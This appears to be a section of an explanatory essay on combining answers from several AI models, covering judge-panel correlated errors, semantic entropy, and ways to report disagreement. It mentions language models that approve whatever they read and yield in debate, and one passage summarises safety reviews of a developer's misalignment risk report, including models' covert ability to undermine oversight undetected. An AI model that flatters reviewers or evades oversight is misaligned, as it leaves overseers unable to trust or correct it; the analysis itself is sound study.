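Researchers often have several language models grade an answer and report the majority verdict or the average score. The panel that judged compliance with the Model Spec consisted of Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the same principle differently. The 9.7 percent above counts an answer as a violation if at least two judges found a problem with it. If one judge's objection is enough, the figure is 49.4 percent. Someone who saw only the majority verdicts would not know how much the result depended on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts.

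Averaging can also produce a figure that no judge's labels support. Lee and colleagues had five models label the same 120 answers. Mistral Large put 47 percent of them in the "each role in turn" category, while the other four judges put between 18 and 24 percent there. The mean would be about 26 percent, above the figures from those four and far below Mistral's. It would also hide that Mistral probably applied the category more broadly. The researchers relied on one judge and reported the others separately.

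Agreement on a panel can mislead too, because judges make the same mistakes. The usual correction estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation this is k, and with perfect correlation it is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so the panel was worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth fewer than three.

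All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". "Wrong" here means different from the reference label, so if some reference labels were chosen by only a narrow majority, a few of the mistakes might be defensible minority views.

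*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when the panel was unanimous. In one test, ten judges compared 100 pairs of responses. Treating the result as 1,000 separate votes makes it look far more certain than treating it as 100 pairs, and can change the conclusion. Using models from different developers, other prompts or new training runs didn't remove the judges' shared errors.

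Publishing each judge's verdict would reveal disagreements, but not a mistake that all the judges share. Finding a shared mistake requires an outside check, such as having people examine a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### Agreeing that a model is safe

People who assess a model's safety can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, partly because the models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. The report also argued that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, partly because of Anthropic's own alignment tests, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

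In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

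Anthropic's and METR's reasons overlap but are not the same. Anthropic relied on limited capabilities, good behaviour and safeguards together, while METR relied mostly on limited capabilities. Their agreement is firmer than that of Mongin's bridge-builders, whose unanimity was spurious because their expectations contradicted each other. But it may not last, since capabilities are the most likely of these factors to change.

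Two assessors can agree on the total risk from a model while disagreeing about its components. In an invented example, harm requires that a model is misaligned, that it is capable enough to act on this, and that the safeguards fail. One assessor puts the three probabilities, each given the ones before it, at 2, 20 and 25 percent, and another puts them at 10, 2 and 50 percent. Both calculate a risk of 0.1 percent. If the next model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the first assessor's estimate rises to 0.5 percent and the second's to 5 percent. Averaging their original estimates would give 0.1 percent and hide the disagreement that led to this gap.

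The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" but not all of the case for it. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe was complete, and rejected the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from widespread, undetected misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes in its report that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

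Earlier METR reviews followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low, citing limited capabilities, but disputed one of Anthropic's central claims. METR's March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 found several supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's weeks of use without a major incident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate risk of AI speeding up AI research, agreed that catastrophe was unlikely but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

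In this case the disagreement is well documented, because Anthropic and METR both published their reasoning. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. The disagreement is hidden only when someone summarises the two documents as "the company and an independent reviewer both rated the risk as low".

### The steps side by side

| Step | What goes in | What disappears | What record remains |
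|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Several raters' labels | Minority views and who held them | Individual labels, if the dataset includes them |
| Reward-model ensembles | Several models' scores | Which model objected | Separate scores, if developers save them |
| Conflicting instructions | Roles with equal authority | The conflict and the side taken | The prompt, which users seldom see |
| Written principles | Principles that pull in different directions | Which principle prevailed | The principles, but often not the reason for a ranking |
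| Panels of model judges | Several verdicts or scores | Dissent and differences of interpretation | Individual verdicts, if researchers publish them |
| Safety reviews | Several assessors' conclusions | The different reasons for them | The full reports, if they are public |

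## How can a system detect incompatible answers, and what should it report?

A developer who keeps the separate answers can check them for conflict before combining them. Variance is the obvious statistic to check, but it can't distinguish one broad group of answers from two opposed camps, as these two sets of ten estimates show:

| | Estimates | Mean | Variance | Estimates within 5 of the mean |
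|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad group | 32, 38, 46, 46, 50, 50, 54, 54, 62, 68 | 50 | 100 | 6 |
| Two camps | 40 (five times), 60 (five times) | 50 | 100 | 0 |

A program could count how many sources gave an answer close to the combined one. Written answers have no average or variance, so a program first needs some way to compare their meanings.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets might correctly answer KRAS G12C on some runs but answer KRAS G12D on others.

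Their software samples ten answers to a question. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. The probability of a group is the sum of its answers' probabilities. If the groups have probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the semantic entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ).

Developers who can't see the probabilities can calculate entropy from each group's share of the samples, which works about as well. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if all are in one group, 0.33 for a nine-to-one split, 0.69 for an even split between two groups, and 2.30 if each sample is in its own group.

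Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six models on five sets of 400 questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

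For longer texts, they split a passage into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This could also reveal contested claims in a merged answer, but it might miss conflicts between claims. In the example of the drive across the river, it would show that the samples disagreed about the route and the departure time, but not that the north road requires the earlier start.

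Answers with different meanings can be compatible. When researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although both answers can be true. Counting only contradictory answers as disagreement would avoid this mistake.

### Errors that every sample shares

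Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats consistently are wrong.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on newer models and seven benchmarks. Among the questions that the models got wrong, all the samples formed one group for 39 percent on a set of ambiguous questions and for 99 percent on a set of financial texts with easily confused names. Farquhar and colleagues had obtained 0.790 on the same kind of measure for which semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 with GPT-5.4, which was often no better than guessing.

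Part of this drop may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They measured how similar the texts were instead of checking whether each answer implied the other, and two financial summaries that differ in one figure are very similar texts. A related score that used the similarity values directly, without forming groups, reached 0.75 on the financial texts, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy.

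Asking other models can expose some of the errors that a model's own samples share. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) studied five small models on ten long-form tasks. When a model's own samples agreed, the other models disagreed with its answer more if that answer was wrong.

Different models often make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this is more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

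Even so, disagreement would have been a useful warning on this test. The vote was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent. In about nine out of ten cases where the vote failed, then, at least one dissenting model had the right answer. A system that flagged every dissent would have caught those cases, though it would probably also have flagged many questions on which the vote was right.

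### Asking the sources

A more direct test is to show each source the combined answer and ask whether it accepts that answer. If none does, the answer is an unendorsed compromise. The test also works when drivers chose different sides of the tree but would accept either, since all of them would still reject the middle. For probability forecasts, a program can check how probable the combined value is under each source's forecast.

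The test is less reliable with language models, because they tend to approve of whatever they read. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

Suppose a model in the acceptance test accepts 96 percent of good combined answers and rejects 25 percent of bad ones, and half of the answers are bad. A rejection is then much more informative than an acceptance. An acceptance raises the chance that the answer is good from 50 to only 56 percent, while a rejection raises the chance that it is bad from 50 to 86 percent.

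Jain and colleagues used this asymmetry by letting any four of the 14 models veto a piece of feedback. The veto let through 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. It caught only 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, though that was more than the 19.2 percent a majority vote caught.

A system can test whether a model's approval is informative by also showing it a conflicting answer from another model. If a model that has just diagnosed appendicitis also accepts "kidney stone" as the diagnosis, its approval of a compromise is weak evidence that the compromise agrees with its own answer.

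The timing of the question matters too. The forecasters who each gave 70 percent might reject a combined forecast of 84 percent until they learned that their evidence was independent. But models in a debate sometimes give in just because the others disagree. So it is best to ask both before and after the sources see one another's reasons, and to record both answers.

### Two diagnoses and six possible outputs

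Once a system has found a conflict, it has several options besides averaging. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose a clinic has no scanner, and ten samples from a model split six to four in favour of appendicitis. These invented scores rate three possible actions from 0 to 100:

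| Action | If appendicitis | If kidney stone | Expected score at 60 percent appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 95 | 40 | 73 |
| Give painkillers and send home | 5 | 95 | 41 |
| Keep overnight and repeat the tests | 75 | 90 | 81 |

A source that is sure of appendicitis would operate, and one that is sure of a kidney stone would send the patient home. The system could report any of the following:

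| Output | For this patient | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most central existing answer | Appendicitis, so operate | One coherent answer from a source | The reader doesn't learn of the other diagnosis |
| Full distribution | 60 percent appendicitis, 40 percent kidney stone | Each diagnosis and its support | The reader has to work out what to do |
| Conditional answer | Operate if the tests point to appendicitis, and give painkillers if they point to a stone | Each answer with its assumption | The reader must be able to check the condition in time |
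| Hedge by expected value | Keep overnight | The effect of both probabilities and stakes on the choice | Someone has to score the outcomes |
| Cautious lower bound | Keep overnight | Protection against the worst outcome | The choice ignores how likely that outcome is |
| Referral to a person | A surgeon should review the conflicting answers | All the answers, if the surgeon sees them | The surgeon's time, and a delay |

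Minimum Bayes risk selection returns the sample that is most similar, on average, to the other samples. It can only return an existing answer, but that answer may be a compromise. Suppose one of the six appendicitis samples instead recommends painkillers and discharge, with surgery tomorrow. Say the similarity is 0.8 between two answers with the same diagnosis, 0.2 between two with opposite diagnoses, and 0.6 between the mixed answer and every other answer. The mixed answer then averages 0.6, an appendicitis answer 0.51 and a kidney-stone answer 0.44, so the method returns the mixed answer.

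*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives a similar example with a customer-service model. The model had to write either instructions to fix a router or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The standard method chose a reply that contained some of each.

They also tested the method on 3,000 sets of candidate replies that differed in purpose, emotion or format. It chose the best reply within a group of the same type in only 36 or 48 percent of cases, depending on the similarity measure. Their alternative methods give more weight to similarity within a group, and on one benchmark this raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points.

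Calculating a new answer can work better than choosing an existing one. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) converts the sampled answers into a form suited to the task and calculates the answer with the lowest expected loss, which may match none of the samples. In its experiments, this method beat choosing the most central sample.

**The full distribution.** Puri and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to list three possible diagnoses at once, and compared it with three separate samples from a model with ordinary training. The new model generated less text and did better on a score based on the number of correct diagnoses in each set, with 0.79 against 0.62. But its first listed diagnosis was correct 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random sample from the ordinary model. On the other two benchmarks, general questions and programming, single-answer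 accuracy didn't fall.

The researchers also trained a version that gives a probability for each diagnosis. These probabilities can be crude. In one example, the model ranked pneumonia above bronchitis in its reasoning but then gave each 30 percent.

Models also have trouble describing the range of answers they would give. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, found this even in reasoning models, but sampling many answers and then summarising them worked. To score a summary, they take a new answer from the first model, hide one word, and have a second model predict that word, once from the summary and once from the samples. A summary scores higher when the two predictions are closer.

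Some conflicts disappear once the assumptions behind each answer are explicit, and the system can then report a conditional answer. In the ox example, 1,200 pounds is a good estimate of the dressed weight, and 2,000 pounds is a good one for the live weight. Similarly, the notes in the council that Wu and colleagues tested could show that two competing estimates covered different years or populations.

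A condition is useful only if the reader can check it before acting. "If it is appendicitis, operate" is true but doesn't help a doctor who can't tell whether the patient has appendicitis. The list of conditions may also be incomplete, since the patient could have an illness that none of them covers.

**The hedge and the lower bound.** With these scores, the hedge and the cautious rule both choose to keep the patient overnight, which no source that was sure of its diagnosis would recommend. They differ when one diagnosis is much more likely. At 90 percent appendicitis, operating has an expected score of 89.5 and waiting has 76.5, so the hedge switches to surgery. The cautious rule still waits, because the worst score for waiting is 75 and the worst for surgery is 40. Neither recommendation shows what the sources disagreed about, so the system should report the disagreement separately for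 the next doctor.

### Does keeping disagreement visible help?

Aghaebe and colleagues tested whether models write better summaries of film reviews if a separate program combines the critics' opinions first. Their test set had 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews each. A language model recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, including the plot, visuals and pacing. The program then found the set of seven verdicts closest to the critics' opinions, and another language model turned those verdicts into a summary.

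For comparison, the same models also wrote summaries directly from the reviews. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each summary showed disagreement, with 10 as the highest score:

| Model | Directly from the reviews | After merging opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first helped the Llama models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models and worsened GPT-5's score. Part of the Llama gain came from getting the models to do the task at all. In the published example, both Llama models responded to the reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary.

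Merging also probably didn't preserve disagreement between critics. No rule linked the seven aspects, so if each critic simply likes or dislikes an aspect, the closest set of verdicts is the majority opinion on each one, whether 55 or 95 percent of critics hold it. The model writing the summary can contrast good visuals with a weak script, but except in a tie, its input doesn't show whether critics disagreed about either one.

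The scores may also be unreliable. When Kirchhof and colleagues had a language model compare complete summaries with ones that left out some possibilities, it preferred the complete summary only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for their own measure. They used a different judge and task, but a model's rating is weak evidence that a summary has left nothing out.

Najera and colleagues' method for analysing public comments preserves more of the disagreement. It stores each model's label with the model's name, sorts the comments by how the models disagree, and directs people to the disputed ones. All four models agreed on only 1.4 percent of the comments when they could name themes freely, and on 29.9 percent when they used the nutrition experts' list of themes. Deep disagreement fell from 78.3 to 12.4 percent with the list.

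Referral can also create a lot of work. Even with the experts' list, the models did not fully agree on 883 of the 1,260 comments. An agency could limit the review to the 266 comments on which the models disagreed deeply or differed about whether the writer supported the rule.

Seeing the models' labels seemed to help the person who had labelled 40 of the comments. They then revised 21 of their own labels. For one comment, a quotation that a model had picked out showed them that their label was too narrow because it covered only the health of poorer people. But the study didn't measure whether the revised labels were better. It also didn't have anyone reread the comments without seeing the models' labels, so some of the revisions may have come from taking a second look.

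### When the reader needs one answer

Many readers need a single recommendation. The clinic has to decide tonight what to do with its patient, and an agency eventually has to issue one rule. Conditional advice doesn't help if they find out whether the condition holds only after they decide.

A report can give one recommendation without hiding the conflict. In the patient's case, it could read: "Keep the patient overnight. Six of ten analyses indicate appendicitis and four indicate a kidney stone, so repeat the tests in the morning." Someone in a hurry can stop after the first sentence, and a doctor who takes over later can see what is still uncertain.

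Some disagreements don't affect the decision. With the scores above, keeping the patient overnight is best whenever the probability of appendicitis is between about 7 and 71 percent. Forecasts of 20 and 60 percent are far apart, but keeping the patient overnight is best under both. Forecasts of 60 and 80 percent are closer together, but operating is best under the second. The clinic needs to know about this disagreement more urgently, though a researcher might want to know about both.

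Displaying disagreement can also create false balance, making a view with little support look like one side of an even dispute. "Some analyses indicate appendicitis and others a kidney stone" is true whether the split is six to four or 99 to one. Aghaebe and colleagues scored summaries lower for exaggerating minority views, as well as for implying agreement where critics were split.

Reporting how many answers fall on each side helps, but agreement among nine of ten samples from one model doesn't make their answer 90 percent likely to be right. Sources also differ in reliability. With the experts' list, Gemini's themes matched the reference labels 70 percent of the time and Mistral's only 41 percent, so showing their labels side by side could make them look equally trustworthy. A system that has such track records should show them, although they can't settle a dispute about values.

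Leaving out answers that only a few models gave would avoid false balance but would also remove some correct answers. On about 14 percent of the Colombian law questions, the vote was wrong and at least one dissenting model was right.
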